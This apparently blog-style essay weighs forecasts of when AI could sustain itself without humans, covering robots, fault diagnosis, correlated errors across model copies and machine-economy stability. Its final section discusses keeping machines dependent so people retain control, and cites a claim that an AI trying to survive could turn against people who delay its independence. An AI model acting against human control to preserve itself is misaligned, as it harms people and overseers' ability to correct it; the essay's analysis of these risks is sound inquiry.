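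Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has tried to make the question precise. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings, then to mine quartz, make chips and put up new data centres. She later debated the forecast with Lee, and the table summarises the positions of Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

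| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could sustain itself | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median estimate 50 years |
| Chance that it never will | No figure | 10–20% |
| Main weakness of today's humanoid robots | Probably their intelligence | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| People still needed once robots do most of the work | Perhaps only thousands | Millions or more |

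These estimates are informed guesses. Cotra thinks AI needs tens of millions of people today, but she would like someone to count them across the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres. Without that count, it is hard to tell how fast the number is falling.

An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-diagnosis, self-repair and a supply of spare parts. Yamakawa asked several chatbots how hard each would be to achieve, and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century. The list is sensible, but the forecast is shaky because the ratings mostly reflect what chatbots of that time had absorbed from their training.

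### Thinking work

Spaceflight and aviation offer some evidence on whether AI could run without people, provided thinking work is considered separately from physical work. Engineers have had to diagnose faults on the Shuttle, the International Space Station and Voyager 1 that no onboard program recognised. The automation on those vehicles followed rules, or models of known failures, that people had written beforehand, so it was bound to get stuck on anything they had left out. Its failures are therefore little evidence of how software that can read a manual, form a theory and write a new program would perform.

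Current AI agents can do much of that. In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes coding agents that work for long periods, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another. The Voyager 1 repair was this kind of work, and AI has already planned Mars rover routes that engineers then checked.

Cotra suggests judging automation by what would happen to output if all the people left:

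- At adequacy, machines can barely keep going alone. Output falls, but not to zero.
- At parity, removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people.
- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

Tractors and harvesters let a few people do the work of many, but without anyone to run them, there would be no harvest. Similarly, Eutelsat cut its number of satellite operators by about 90%, but that doesn't show that the fleet could run without any, because the remaining operators may do work that the software can't.

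AI research is nearly all thinking work, but Cotra thought agents left to do it by themselves would probably get stuck within weeks. She was unsure, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. In January she had named learning on the job and long-term memory as weak points. Both matter for diagnosing faults. During Apollo 12, a controller recognised the scrambled telemetry because he remembered it from an earlier test. But AI is improving so quickly that the weaknesses she listed in January may no longer have applied by December.

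A better test would be to give an AI agent the data that engineers had at the start of a real emergency and see whether it finds the fault in the time they had. Old cases such as Voyager 1 would make poor tests because their solutions are public and a model may have learned them in training. Operators could instead run agents alongside their own teams on new faults, without letting the agents send commands, and compare the results. The tests would need to include unusual faults, since existing software already handles many ordinary ones.

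### Physical work

Some diagnosis has to be done by hand. On the space station in 2007, cosmonauts found the wet connector pins by sight and touch, not with their instruments, and touch is one of the things robots are worst at. In the debate with Lee, the interviewer Clara Collier summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so robots lack the data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot could compensate with other sensors, as driverless cars add radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to their cameras.

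Price may not be much of an obstacle. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. It calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of that labour and six weeks contain 1,008, the calculation assumes that the robot works day and night and never breaks down.

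Lee thinks breakdowns are the main problem. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. In a week of continuous work it would replace about $5,000 of labour, so each repair, including transport, would have to cost less than that. Without people, other robots would have to do the repairs, and they would break down too.

Manufacturing takes time too. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra uses as an example, and double their output every year. If none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after about 14 and a billion after about 17. This roughly matches Lee's estimate that getting from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. So the two roughly agree on how fast factories can grow, but Lee doesn't think today's robots are good enough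 to count as the start of the trend, and Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size might need only millions of machines. If the trend can start with today's robots and millions are enough, this arithmetic makes ten years possible.

Waymo's driverless taxis are the nearest thing to a precedent. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement meant cutting the mishandled situations by a factor of 100. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build cars and get permission to run them. I would not read this as straightforward support for the sceptics.

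Driverless cars did eventually arrive, and Cotra thinks their limited intelligence was the main cause of the delay. If the same is true of humanoid robots, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

Even then, the last few tasks could keep many people employed. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and hiring someone for the rest, because this is cheaper than buying a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are also in different places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile and can't spend the rest of the day working at a chip factory in Taiwan.

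Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down either. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

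Trial and error is a reasonable plan when mistakes do little harm. A chip factory can scrap a bad batch and try again, and SpaceX can lose a satellite and learn from it. But trial and error is a poor plan when the power grid that the AI runs on is failing, because the damage may be done before the AI learns how to prevent it.

### Many copies of one model

An AI workforce would probably consist largely of copies. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and every copy has the same weights. If a model has learned something false about how a pump fails, so have all its copies. The Shuttle's four primary computers similarly agreed with one another on the wrong timing.

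Copies don't always give the same answer, because models write with some randomness and each copy may receive different data. Asking several copies will therefore catch careless slips. To use invented numbers, suppose that one copy misdiagnoses a new kind of fault one time in ten, and that half of these errors come from a false belief that all the copies share. The beta-factor formula then gives the chance that three copies are all wrong as 0.05 + 0.05³, or just over 5%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. With a thousand copies, the chance that all are wrong would still be 5%.

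Using models from different companies should help, though probably less than one would hope. Developers train them on much of the same text, and Knight and Leveson found that even programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, argue in the supplement to their book that a superintelligence could eventually design AI minds far more diverse than people are. That may be possible, but somebody would have to check that the minds failed in different ways and didn't just sound different.

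People also share errors. Everyone in a control room wrongly accepted that a leaking drink bag had put water in an astronaut's helmet. People tend to catch such errors when they get new evidence or hear from someone with a different background, and designers could give an AI team access to both.

### Would a machine economy stay stable?

Even if AI and robots did take over all the work, people also disagree about whether such a system could keep itself under control for long. This disagreement centres on backups and error correction.

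The pessimists' theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, is about what happens once artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human mental work) forms a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Its supporters argue that parts and programs that last longer or get copied more often will become more common, whatever their designers intended. They think that over a long period this will push the whole system to expand and make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that no design could prevent it.

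A critic commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a post that summarises the theory, objected that small errors don't have to build up. The critic argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an AI could spend extra resources on backups so that errors cancelled out. A supporter of the theory replied that backups work well in aeronautics, "where the code base itself is not constantly changing", but might not work for machines that keep learning and rebuilding themselves. Another reply cited the door that came off a Boeing aircraft in flight as an example of small oversights getting past every control procedure.

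Aerospace software does change, as on the Shuttle and the A320, and the supporters are right that such changes can introduce faults that backups don't catch. But the remedy for most of the A320s was to go back to the previous version. An AI could also keep old versions and try new ones on a few machines first. The Boeing door shows that controls can miss something, but not that the misses must accumulate until the whole system is out of control. The post leaves the proof of that premise to other work.

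The two sides also mean different things by failure. The theory's supporters consider a machine economy to have failed when it stops being safe for people, even if it is running perfectly well. The theory assumes that AI can manage without people, so it doesn't support the claim that AI will always need them.

Error correction can be very effective against one problem, random copying errors. Suppose a robot's design takes up 10 billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping when copied. About one copy in 100 will contain an error. A common type of code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets a computer repair any single flipped bit in the block. An error then survives only if two bits flip in the same block, which happens in about one copy in 2.5 trillion if flips are independent. Evolution needs changes that pass from one generation to the next,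 and random copying errors would supply almost none at that rate.

*To evolve or not to evolve*, an engineering paper on self-replicating machines in space, proposes codes of this kind to stop the machines from evolving. But a code only keeps a copy faithful to its original. If a machine rewrites its own software as it learns, the code will preserve the new version, including any mistakes. A code also can't correct for a worn tool that makes every new part slightly the wrong shape. The paper therefore proposes other limits, such as fixing the neural weights so that the machines can't learn while they work.

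This makes it hard for a machine economy to be both stable and independent. Machines that can't learn are easier to keep stable, but like the onboard software of older spacecraft, they would be unable to handle unforeseen events. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would have to invent new technology as it ran out of resources, so it would have to keep learning. It would also need to test its own changes and reverse the bad ones, work that engineers now do for aircraft and spacecraft.

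The same paper also proposes deliberately keeping the machines dependent on Earth for sodium and chlorine, so that people could stop them from multiplying by cutting off the supply. For AI in general, Lee similarly proposes keeping people firmly in control of power stations, factories and other physical infrastructure. But Yamakawa thought that delaying AI's independence to keep people's bargaining power could itself turn the AI against them if it was trying to survive.
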